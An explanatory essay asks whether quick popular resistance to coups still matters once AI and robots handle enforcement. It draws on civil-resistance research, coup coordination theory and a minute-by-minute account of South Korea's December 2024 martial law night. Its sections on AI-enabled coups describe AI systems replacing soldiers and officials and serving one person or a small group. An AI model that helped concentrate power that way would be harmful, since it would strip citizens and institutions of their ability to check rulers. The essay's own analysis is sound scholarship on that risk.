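# Does Fast Resistance to a Seizure of Power Still Matter if Enforcement Is Automated?

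## Why seizures of power have needed obedient people

A seizure of power is an illegal or unconstitutional taking of state power by soldiers, a sitting leader or another small group. In a military coup, officers remove a government by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader who came to office lawfully shuts the legislature, overrides the courts or cancels an election, and goes on governing. Political scientists distinguish both from backsliding, in which a head of state removes checks on the office from within the political system. Backsliding can take years, and in extreme cases it ends in an executive coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and reports that coups have since become rarer while concern about backsliding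 has grown.

People seizing power can occupy a palace and a television station in a night, but they need longer to get barracks, ministries, courts and provincial police stations to follow their orders. The period in which a new ruler turns initial control into obedience across the state is called consolidation. Opponents can use the same period to organize resistance, which is called counter-mobilization. They may protest, strike, vote against the ruler in parliament or, if they are officials, refuse instructions.

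Defection is any withdrawal of obedience by people who serve the ruler, whether a general changes sides, a battalion stays in its barracks or a clerk works slowly. Shirking is defection by people who appear to obey while doing little or nothing. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025), a talk by a Harvard scholar of protest movements, gives an example from Serbia in 2000, when crowds gathered to stop Slobodan Milošević from stealing an election. Commanders told the police to fire on unarmed demonstrators outside parliament, and the police pretended not to hear. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nobody carried it out, and knew they had won. Shirking takes less courage than mutiny because a policeman never has to refuse openly, and his commander may struggle to tell shirking from confusion.

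A ruler consolidating power needs these people most for enforcement capacity, the ability to find, stop, arrest, detain or kill opponents and to hold key places. Enforcement is automated when machines can carry it out without a person agreeing at the moment of action. A gun turret that selects and shoots its own targets qualifies, but a drone whose pilot decides when to fire does not, because the pilot can refuse. Many systems are partly automated. A camera network can pick a demonstrator's face out of a crowd, for example, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

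### Why rulers depend on cooperation

The idea that servants of the state can block its actions by refusing to obey is old. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him, and that they could be free by ceasing to serve.

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) made a similar claim by distinguishing power from violence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements and can, up to a point, do without large numbers of people. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, she observed, but revolutions can still succeed because that superiority lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, the arms changed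 hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders. Arendt read the journey as a request for support that he could not get by command alone and had to win with concessions.

Arendt accepted that a tyrant's helpers may be few, but she held that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She named robot soldiers as the one development that could change this, because they might let a single person kill anyone he chose by pushing a button. Her February 1969 essay *Reflections on Violence* cited a forecast that such machines would make human soldiers unnecessary "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist largely of people, which is a reason to be careful about dates in newer versions of the worry.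 Arendt also did not think that unarmed crowds always win against human soldiers. She thought Gandhi's strategy, which worked against Britain, would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar, turned the idea into a working theory for activists. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he argues that rulers depend on the cooperation of the population and its institutions for all their power. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, lists Sharp's six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors, material resources, and sanctions. People supply all six and could withhold them. Sanctions, for instance, are punishments that somebody has to carry out. Sharp found no single reason why people obey, and named habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification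 with the ruler, indifference and lack of confidence. He also insisted that grumbling threatens no one and that subjects have to actively withdraw their consent. Martin's main criticism is that the theory treats obedience as something individuals give or withhold and neglects the structures, including markets, bureaucracies and technology, that make refusal hard.

Scholars of civil resistance usually say that a ruler depends on pillars of support, the groups and institutions whose continuing help keeps the ruler in power. Chenoweth names the military and security forces, the police, business elites, state media and civil servants. A movement has to loosen these groups' loyalty but does not have to defeat them, and Chenoweth describes how successful movements have done so. They draw in people of different classes, regions and parties. They vary their tactics, for instance by calling people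 to stay at home for three days after a run of marches, which puts pressure on the economy and exposes fewer people to gunfire. When the ruler uses violence against people who plainly do not deserve it, they make the violence backfire, so that it costs the ruler more support than it saves. At some point one of the groups withdraws its support, and the ruler faces a crisis that opponents can use.

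### The argument against speed

From this theory it is a short step to the view that fast resistance will stop mattering once machines do the enforcing. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Resistance has defeated seizures of power mainly by causing defection.
2. Speed matters because it causes defection before the new ruler has consolidated.
3. Automation removes the ruler's need for people who could defect.
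4. So speed loses its point.

Researchers can test Premise 1 by counting historical cases. They have compared campaigns and coups in which soldiers and police refused orders with others in which they obeyed. If resistance usually succeeded after soldiers and police defected, that would support the premise without proving it, because soldiers may also abandon rulers who are already losing. The word "mainly" in the premise also matters. If strikes, courts or foreign governments can bring down a new ruler whose forces stay loyal, fast resistance still has some value when enforcement is automated.

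The evidence relevant to premise 2 is the timing of coups and how soldiers make up their minds in the first hours. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by creating the impression that success is inevitable, which discourages opposition. Early resistance challenges that impression while officers are still guessing which side will win. Early action might also help in ways that don't require soldiers to change their minds. For example, opponents might secure a parliament building or a communications network before the new ruler does.

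Premise 3 is the new part, and its fullest statement is in two works from 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators rely on others: armies need personnel, governments need civil servants, and economies need workers. They argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes might achieve nothing if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and a new ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

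Forethought's April 2025 report attaches heavy conditions to the claim that AI could replace the people a seizure of power has needed. The AI systems would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and control robots that fully replace human soldiers. The report described such capabilities as much more advanced than anything that then existed, though it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. Governments and armies would also have to deploy the systems, at least for the route in which machines openly replace soldiers and officials. Forethought does not claim that machines would be blindly loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make military AI follow the law, but fears that a war scare or an insistent head of state will override it. Such safeguards matter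 to premise 3 as much as the machines' abilities do, because an automated force with rules against obeying unlawful orders could still refuse them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which nobody plots to seize power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them for taxes, labor and military service. Security forces tie a government to its population in two ways. A government that antagonizes its own forces, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, risks having them overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties, and AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. The closest existing parallel the paper gives is the rentier state, which lives on oil or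 similar income and can be less responsive to its taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI are enough, because competing governments that want cheaper and more obedient administration will keep adopting them. Their argument assumes less than Forethought's about how AI develops, but at least as much about how capable it eventually becomes. By the end, machines outcompete people in almost every social function, which the systems of 2025 did not come close to doing.

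The two accounts differ on how much a fast response could help. In a coup of the kind Forethought describes, somebody takes over on a particular day, and people could at least respond that day. If years of lawful purchasing and staff cuts gradually remove the capacity to refuse, resisting in the hours after a takeover is too late, and people would have needed to resist long before, when the budgets were voted on.

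Testing premise 3 therefore takes evidence of what drones, robots, cameras and software can do in 2026 without a person consenting to each act, and of how many operators, engineers, suppliers, officials and taxpayers a ruler with such machines would still need. For the conclusion itself, past cases in which human soldiers and police simply obeyed are a partial substitute for cases with robots. What fast resistance achieved in those countries gives some idea of how much it would matter when no enforcer refuses. The comparison is imperfect in both directions, since human forces get tired, expect pay and may still change sides, while machines can break down or be hacked.

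### Three ways to be safe from defection

"Need for people who could defect" can mean several things, and an argument that shifts between them will seem stronger than it is.

Rulers can make their forces less likely to defect without any AI. Chenoweth lists six methods that governments now use. They teach recruits that friendly protesters are agents of a foreign enemy, pay off the inner circle in advance, and split the security services so that one unit's defection does not spread. They also have protesters beaten by men in plain clothes who cannot be traced to an institution, purge people they suspect of disloyalty, and jail or even execute others for it. Chenoweth links such techniques to the falling success of mass movements over the past decade, so if fast resistance has already lost some of its value, automation need not be the cause. But these methods never guarantee obedience, because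 the ruler still depends on what thousands of people will do under strain, and a large, sudden protest can still lead them to defect.

A ruler may need so few people that refusal by everyone else changes nothing. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Machines reduce the number needed further by letting each loyal person do the work of many, so a ruler would not have to automate a whole army. Members of such a force could still defect, but they would be a small group chosen for their loyalty. The broad participation that Chenoweth finds in successful movements helps less here, because a protest could win over most of the country's conscripts without reaching the one brigade the ruler depends on.

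Last, there are forces with no people in them, which is what Arendt meant by robot soldiers and what Forethought means by fully autonomous military systems. Such a force has no soldiers who could pretend not to hear an order. Roger Berkowitz, who took up Arendt's passage in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), granted that drones still need builders, programmers and maintainers, so no tyrant is fully independent of other people. He took little comfort in this, because he thought programmers and electricians could justify their work to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents could justify arresting and killing dissenters. Whether he was right depends on the particular workers and what they know about how their work is used. A technician who services a drone in a hangar never has to look at the crowd, which may not know the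 hangar exists.

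## How much refusal by soldiers and police has decided outcomes

Most of the cross-national evidence on refusal traces back to one comparison of armed and unarmed resistance. In their 2008 journal article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth challenged the prevailing view among political scientists that opposition movements choose violence because it works better. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a book of the same name, which activists and journalists have relied on since.

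Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, counting as a campaign any connected series of mass actions in pursuit of a political goal. Nearly all aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. They recorded whether each campaign relied mainly on violence and whether it achieved its goal. Unarmed campaigns were more than twice as effective as armed ones, which Chenoweth and Stephan attributed to participation. People who would never join a guerrilla band can join a boycott, and larger movements do more to weaken the support a ruler depends on. In Dawson College's *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017), an essay prompted by events in Egypt, Chenoweth reported that defection by security forces greatly raised the chances of success across more than 100 civil resistance campaigns in the same period.

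The book thus makes three claims that readers often treat as one: unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones, unarmed campaigns produce more defection, and campaigns succeed more often when security forces defect. Only the third bears on whether resistance has defeated rulers by causing defection, and it could be true even if the other two were false. Suppose that 40 of 100 armed campaigns and 40 of 100 unarmed campaigns succeeded, and that all 80 successes involved a mutiny while none of the failures did. Unarmed campaigns would then be no more likely to succeed or to produce defection, but defection would still predict success.

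Chenoweth and Stephan also did not limit their data to campaigns against new rulers. Their cases include revolts against long-established governments, resistance to foreign occupation, and wars of secession. Applying their results to the first days of a coup means assuming that soldiers who are not yet used to obeying a new ruler respond to protest much as soldiers do under an old one. They may be readier to refuse orders, since they owe the new ruler nothing, but the campaign data can't show whether they are.

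### Whether the 2026 dispute reaches defection

In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables for their 2011 book, replacing an errata sheet from 2019. The corrected tables are now the right source for the book's estimate of how much defection multiplies a campaign's chances of success.

A replication dated the same month went much further. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, answered "Not Very". They wrote that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to support civil resistance. They also found that modest changes to the statistical models overturned the findings, that unmeasured differences between campaigns could explain them, and that some of the models rested on implausible assumptions. They concluded that the cross-national data give no clear basis for calling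 nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, but they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan defended their work in a working paper of 26 August 2026, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

Christoph Dworschak, a political scientist at the University of York, had raised several of the same objections three years before. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), he re-ran the book's eight main regressions, which estimate how much nonviolence adds to the chance of success after allowing for factors such as a country's population and the severity of repression. He reproduced the estimates, but the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of the eight. The printed tables had marked it as significant in those three because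 Chenoweth and Stephan had tested nonviolence and the number of participants jointly, as a footnote explained.

The most demanding regression that still gave a significant result covered 134 campaigns. Its coefficient for nonviolence was 0.96 (standard error 0.53), which means that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 7.4 times, or from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage.

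Dworschak then asked what would happen if the data were missing some failures. A failed protest movement may leave almost no record, unlike a failed insurgency, which leaves bodies and newspaper reports. He reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns missing from the data, 11 of them nonviolent, and that only three of those 11 succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but thought Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion. To test how much such gaps matter, Dworschak took 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the regression had dropped because of missing values, filled in those values with statistical estimates, and put campaigns from this pool back one at a time. He repeated this 10,000 times for each number of added failures. Adding a single failure usually made the effect of nonviolence statistically insignificant,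 even at the lenient 10% level.

This is less damaging than it sounds. The original result was only just significant at the 10% level, so a small change in the estimate was enough to make it insignificant. Dworschak also points out that the regression holds the number of participants constant, even though nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants. When he removed that control, the estimated advantage of nonviolence grew and held up with more failed campaigns missing from the data, but he still found that an unmeasured difference between campaigns could explain it. He concludes that the statistical evidence is inconclusive and leaves open the possibility that violent and nonviolent campaigns are about equally effective.

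This dispute concerns the comparison of violent with nonviolent campaigns. Neither Dworschak's replication nor the conclusions that Crabtree and Holbein draw from theirs addresses whether campaigns succeed more often when soldiers and police defect. The dispute has therefore not refuted the defection claim, but mostly because the critics were testing something else. Dworschak set aside the book's separate tests of how nonviolence works because they were simpler, some of them plain cross-tabulations, and so less able to rule out other explanations. That caution also applies to defection, which is one of the mechanisms Chenoweth and Stephan propose.

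Gaps in the record of failed movements might matter here too, but they could bias the link between defection and success in either direction. If police crushed a movement in its first week and no foreign newspaper noticed, it probably failed without any defection, and adding such cases would strengthen the link. But historians have more reason to search the archives for mutinies when a ruler has fallen than when he has survived. Policemen who quietly stood aside during a failed uprising may therefore be missing from the record, and counting them would weaken the link.

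### Which kinds of refusal protesters cause

Researchers also define defection differently. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) counts only soldiers or police who break away and openly join the opposition. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) includes desertion and shirking. The Belgrade policemen who pretended not to hear the order to fire count as defectors only under the broader definition.

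Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suspected that evidence on whether nonviolent protest causes defection had stayed limited and mixed partly because different forms of disloyalty were lumped together. They separated these forms, reasoning that each has different drawbacks for members of the security forces. Soldiers weigh the drawbacks of repressing, fighting and getting out, and armed and unarmed opponents change those drawbacks in different ways.

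Their results show the same split. Nonviolent campaigns were more likely to set off large-scale shirking, public criticism of the government or support for the opposition, and withdrawal of support by the forces. Desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns. The pattern makes sense from a soldier's position. A conscript facing an unarmed crowd can do nothing and return to his barracks that evening. In a civil war he may be shot if he does nothing, so to get out he has to run or change sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, have since published a dataset covering both kinds of campaign, which should let other researchers check the result.

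Some refusals are not responses to protest. Dworschak distinguishes defectors from mutineers, who stay in the army and confront their superiors collectively, often over pay. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* classifies more than a third of mutinies as violent. Automated enforcement appeals to rulers partly because it protects them against unpaid soldiers as well as conscientious ones.

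If Dahl and colleagues are right, automation would hurt unarmed movements more than armed ones. Automated enforcement removes shirking by definition. Withdrawing support would also have much less effect, because a ruler who no longer needs the army in the streets loses little when it stays in its barracks. Generals could still denounce the ruler on television, but with fewer troops behind them. Armed opponents would lose the deserters who now bring them rifles and training, though they might capture or hack machines, or find an operator willing to hand some over.

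This inference has a gap because Dahl and colleagues estimated which forms of disloyalty each type of campaign makes more likely, and the form that protesters cause most often need not be the one that brings rulers down. Gates and colleagues report in their brief that widespread defection of any of these kinds substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success and ends it relatively quickly. They add that brutal repression can also end a nonviolent campaign quickly, so a short campaign may have ended through either defection or repression.

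### When divided forces stay loyal

Whether splitting the security forces keeps them loyal seems to depend on why a ruler does it. A ruler who fears a coup builds rival forces to check one another, promotes officers for family or ethnic ties, and discourages joint training. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that defection is more likely where rulers have used a broad set of these measures, which helps explain why governments that look very stable can collapse quickly under unarmed protest. Other governments split their forces to specialize them, training one to fight foreign armies and another to control riots. Dworschak (2020) argues that specialization makes defection less likely, because forces with the right training and equipment expect to win.

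He tested this on 928 campaign-years, a campaign-year being one campaign in one calendar year, from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Some part of the security forces went over to the opposition in 22% of the campaign-years for which the outcome was on record. He measured division with an index that rises with the number of separate ground forces and with how unequal they are in size:

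2√*j* + Σ*s*²

where *j* is the number of forces and *s* is each force's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. A country with five forces, one of which has about 70% of the personnel, scores about 5.

For a country with typical wealth, military spending and political system but a low coup risk, the model predicts that the chance of side-switching in a given campaign-year falls from 76% at a score of 3 to 14% at a score of 5. These figures are not shares of soldiers or rates of successful uprisings. They assume a coup risk of −4 on a scale that runs from −4.5 to 7.68, and few countries have a risk that low. At the median coup risk, Dworschak's published equation gives a smaller but still large fall, from about 42% to about 16%. At high coup risk, more division probably goes with more side-switching, though he is less sure of this reversal and puts its probability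 at 83%.

Dworschak's data use a narrow definition of defection. Specialized riot police who never go over to the opposition may still stand by and do nothing, and the data would not show it. More than a third of the campaign-years also had no record of whether anyone defected, so the model estimated those outcomes.

Even with these reservations, the article suggests that machines would help some rulers much more than others. A government with well-funded, specialized police already runs a fairly low risk that they will change sides, so automation would remove only a small remaining risk. A ruler who distrusts his officers, underfunds the army and promotes his relatives has the least reliable forces, so he would gain the most from replacing them. But he may also be the least able to buy and maintain the machines.

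### Whether soldiers decide the outcome or follow it

Soldiers who defect may cause a ruler's fall, or they may defect because they see that he is about to fall. If the second explanation is right, defection would be correlated with successful resistance in the data even if it contributed nothing.

There are good reasons to take the second explanation seriously. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, reviewed ten factors that help or hinder mutiny and singled out two: whether troops receive economic or political benefits from the government, and whether they think the government is fragile, which they judge partly from how foreign states react. When Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to intervene during the East German protests of 1989, security forces learned that the Soviet Union would not rescue the government they served, and many defected. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning,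 and his 2020 model provides tentative evidence of it, since foreign support for the opposition multiplies the odds of side-switching by about four. Foreign support presumably also helps the opposition win in other ways, so it may explain part of the link between defection and victory.

Both explanations apply to Tunisia. In Dworschak's account, the army put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984 under President Habib Bourguiba, who funded it well, although the soldiers resented the work. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. In 2011 the units least able to handle mass protests defected first, and others soon joined them or stopped acting. The first units had their own reasons to refuse, while those that followed could see which side was likely to win, so the defections are not equal evidence of opposition to Ben Ali.

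Most cross-national studies of defection use yearly or coarser records, which cannot show whether the army defected before or after the government began to collapse. If an army changes sides in February and the president flees in March, both events fall in the same campaign-year. A regression cannot distinguish that case from one in which the president lost his ministers in February and his army in March.

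In his McGill University master's thesis, *A long walk to freedom?*, Williamson (2018) analyzed 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006. He found that the longer nonviolent campaigns go on, the less likely they are to succeed, and that they lose participants and defections become rarer. Violent campaigns win at a slow but fairly constant rate. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a study led by Ilker Kalin that also found that nonviolent movements succeed faster.

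Defection and success have declined together, as we would expect if defection causes success. But they would also decline together if strong movements win early and drop out of the data, leaving weak movements that soldiers never had reason to join. Williamson tried to deal with a related problem, that movements choose violence for reasons connected to their prospects, by using a country's fertility rate to predict whether a campaign would be violent. This method works only if fertility affects a campaign's outcome solely through that choice, which is hard to believe because fertility is closely tied to a country's wealth and the age of its people. The method also estimates the effect of nonviolence, not the effect of defection.

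If a ruler would have survived had his soldiers stayed loyal, automated enforcement would remove the event that brought him down. The more past campaigns depended on defection by soldiers and police, the worse their success rates would be as a guide to what protesters could achieve against machines.

If a ruler would have fallen anyway, because his allies had stopped paying or his ministers had resigned, the soldiers' refusal was only a sign that he was losing power. Protesters would then keep most of what made them effective even if enforcement were automated. They could still, for example, persuade a foreign government to cut off the ruler's credit.

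Bandwagoning is less reassuring than this suggests, though. When soldiers abandon a ruler because they think he has already lost, he still loses the ability to go on fighting. Machines do not desert for that reason. With enough of them, he could hold on after human troops would have left, perhaps until his allies changed their minds or the strikers ran out of money. Automation would have the least effect where a ruler falls to something that no amount of force could fix.

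Studies of campaigns also cover only the campaigns that people started, a problem they cannot correct for on their own. The study behind *Replication Data for: Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* compares dictatorships by how far the security forces answer to the dictator personally, which it treats as a sign of loyalty. Where they do, major nonviolent uprisings are less likely, and the forces are more likely to repress the protests that do occur. If people stay home because they expect the forces to obey, the ruler wins but the data don't record it. Comparisons among campaigns would then understate how much loyal forces help a ruler, and perhaps how much automated ones would. The same study notes that close supporters, rather than civilian protesters, topple most dictators. A ruler may still need those supporters after machines replace the riot police.

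### Why movements have been losing since 2010

Refusal may already be less decisive than it was in the period these data cover. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, the Harvard group behind much of Chenoweth's recent work, says that mass movements demanding democracy "have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010". The Lab does not define a movement, a demand for democracy or a defeat alongside this figure, and the rate could change a good deal with each definition. For example, a movement that is still active, or one that wins an election but loses its gains to a coup three years later, might or might not count as defeated.

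The 90% figure can be only partly checked against published data. The latest released version of the campaign dataset from Chenoweth's project stops in 2019, and the version that runs to 2021 had no release date. The figure is best read as an informed summary by the people who keep the count, rather than as a rate comparable to those in the 2011 book, which cover all maximalist campaigns, not only movements for democracy.

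It also differs from a similar-sounding finding. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that democracies have been surprisingly bad at stopping backsliding once it begins, and cites a study of 96 episodes. That finding covers countries whose democracy is eroding, whether or not anyone protested. Democracy can break down without a mass movement, and a movement can fail in a country that was never a democracy, so neither finding can confirm or correct the other.

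Chenoweth links the decline to the methods rulers use to prevent defection, but rulers may also have learned to survive defection when it happens. Protesters would need to respond differently to each. The new disloyalty dataset is little help in distinguishing the two explanations because it ends in 2013, only three years into the decline.

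## What speed contributes, and when it stops helping

Yearly data on campaigns cannot show how soldiers decide what to do on the night of a coup, so the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed them. His book *Seizing Power* combines data on every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 with a close study of seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. It draws on hundreds of hours of interviews, according to Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

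Singh argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what they will do. He rejected two common explanations of how coups are decided, that the stronger force wins, as in a battle, and that the side with more support wins, as in an election. He interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on both sides of failed and successful coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. According to a review in War on the Rocks, they chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

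### Why officers follow their expectations

A small calculation shows how expectations can outweigh preferences. Suppose a commander would rather keep the old government. Standing by it is worth *v* to him however things turn out, and ending up on the losing side would cost him *L*. If he gives the coup a probability *p* of succeeding, joining it costs him (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while staying loyal brings him *v* − *pL*. He does better by joining when

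*p* > 1/2 + *v*/(2*L*)

If an officer's attachment to the government is worth a fifth of what he would lose by backing the wrong side, he will join any coup he thinks has a better than 60% chance of succeeding. His colleagues are making the same calculation about him. They will all stay loyal if they expect one another to, and all join if they expect the coup to succeed, so a coup that most officers dislike can succeed.

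Plotters try to change everybody's guess at once. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook explains it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. One way is to seize the main radio station. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, which fits the theory, since a general who claims to speak for the army is easier to believe than a sergeant.

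In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of Forethought described a quieter method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Some may have agreed and others may have been vague, but if nobody objects, each leaves believing that the rest support the coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could take over this way even if the other nine-tenths preferred the old government, because officers who can't safely tell each other their views can't find out that they are the majority.

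In this account, fast resistance helps by exposing the bluff before officers commit themselves. A crowd outside parliament or a general's refusal on live television gives every officer the same new evidence, and each knows the others have seen it too. A week later, the same refusal would reach officers who have already signed orders, arrested colleagues or sworn loyalty, and who would have to admit they chose wrongly.

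*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) also models a coup as a coordination problem, but only among elites. In his model, a faction's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the center of power, so extra numbers add nothing. Capozza also argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups would reflect how plotters weigh risk against reward. That is a reason for caution about comparisons such as the one between generals and junior officers. If he is right about numbers, a fast crowd can matter only by getting in the way or by changing what armed people and their commanders do.

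### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

South Korean citizens did both when President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup. He declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by majority vote, and the opposition controlled the Assembly, so the declaration would last only if Yoon stopped about half of its 300 members from meeting. At 22:30 his defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, threatened to punish senior commanders who disobeyed.

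At about 22:50 the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, began a livestream on his way to the Assembly. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* quotes him warning that soldiers might arrest lawmakers and asking citizens to come and protect them despite the late hour. By 23:04 police had closed the entrances. About 1,900 officers took part, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. Lee, the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, and other lawmakers got in by climbing over the fence.

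The military published its decree shortly before 23:30. It banned political activity and put the media under military control, but nobody took immediate steps to enforce it. The helicopters carrying special forces had not yet taken off. The troops had been asking the Capital Defense Command for permission to fly through restricted airspace since 22:48, and the command had refused repeatedly because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights. It gave permission at 23:31, after 43 minutes.

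Helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50. By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had arrived, enough to hold the vote. Outside, people formed a human chain to keep soldiers away from the building, and one man stopped an armored vehicle by standing in front of it, according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Democracy and Human Rights Prevail* (2024). Crowd estimates range from about 2,000 to the 4,000 given in Asia Business Daily's *We Were Different*. Troops had sealed the main gates by about 00:22, according to Xinhua reporters in Ghana News Agency's *South Koreans protest against martial law outside parliament*.

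Soldiers broke windows and entered the building at 00:36. Staff had piled furniture against the doors of the chamber and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The session opened at 00:48, at about the time Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. At 01:02, 26 minutes after the soldiers entered, all 190 lawmakers present voted to lift martial law, and nine minutes later the troops began to withdraw. Yoon held out until about 04:30, when his cabinet approved the end of martial law. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* calls the night a literal race between the lawmakers' vote and the soldiers' attempt to lock down the building.

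The troops spent much of that night shirking. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber, because he judged the order to remove lawmakers illegal. Counterintelligence troops on their way to seize an election commission building drove slowly and pulled into rest stops. A lawmaker reported that some of them killed time eating noodles at a convenience store. The national police chief testified that he had ignored a request to track politicians' locations.

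Officers gave these accounts after the coup had failed, while prosecutors were investigating them, so they had reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Some soldiers also acted against the Assembly, including a special forces team that cut the power to part of its basement at 01:06, four minutes after the vote. But the troops never got into the chamber, although several hundred special forces soldiers could presumably have forced their way past office staff wielding fire extinguishers if their commanders had insisted.

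The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, after holding 11 hearings and questioning 16 witnesses. In the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the eight justices said that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their duties. They were rejecting the idea that the swift end of martial law made Yoon's offense less serious. The court did not try to say how much the crowd and the soldiers each contributed, and their effects are hard to separate because a crowd is one of the things that makes soldiers hesitate. Asia Business Daily says the night would have ended differently without the citizens, which is plausible but impossible to check.

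Yoon blamed the number of troops. When his defense minister told him that about 500 had gone to the Assembly, he complained that it should have been 1,000. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection intended to paralyze the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison (Connor 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). A ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027 (UA.News, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*).

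The troops' inaction helped the Assembly because Yoon needed them to act. They had to break into a barricaded room and carry out 190 lawmakers, who had only to stay there and vote. In the coups Singh describes, the plotters already hold the radio station, so they win if everyone else does nothing. Speed mattered in Seoul largely because it got the lawmakers into the room before the soldiers could close it, so Yoon then had to get them out.

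### The same night with an automated cordon

If machines had guarded the Assembly instead of 1,900 police officers, sensors would have covered the fence, drones would have followed anyone who climbed it, and software would have recognized lawmakers and kept them out. No officer would have decided whom to let through. Machines may not be able to do all of this, but the thought experiment shows which parts of the outcome depended on people.

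Automation would have mattered most at the fence. The vote to lift martial law passed with 190 lawmakers present, about 40 more than it needed, so a cordon that kept out another 40 would have prevented it. One lawmaker recalled that some police officers seemed not to know what to do, and unsure officers leave gaps. If machines had watched the fence perfectly, only lawmakers who arrived before it closed could have voted. The police closed the entrances 37 minutes after Yoon's declaration, and the vote came 155 minutes after it. Lawmakers would still have gained by moving fast, but they would have had about a quarter of the time.

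The helicopters are a more ambiguous case. A system that approved military flights automatically would have saved Yoon 43 minutes, enough to land special forces when few lawmakers had arrived. But the officers who refused permission were applying a rule that flights over central Seoul need a stated purpose, and software could apply the same rule without anyone needing courage. That software would have obstructed Yoon as long as nobody could switch the rule off.

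Replacing the troops with robots would not have removed Kwak either. He was in the chain of command between the president and the troops, and he could still have told robots to stay out of the chamber. To bypass him, Yoon would have needed machines that took orders directly from the president and that someone had programmed to hurt people. The man who stopped the armored vehicle relied on its driver being unwilling to run him over. Whether a driverless vehicle stops depends on a choice that an engineer or official made earlier, perhaps years before anyone considered martial law.

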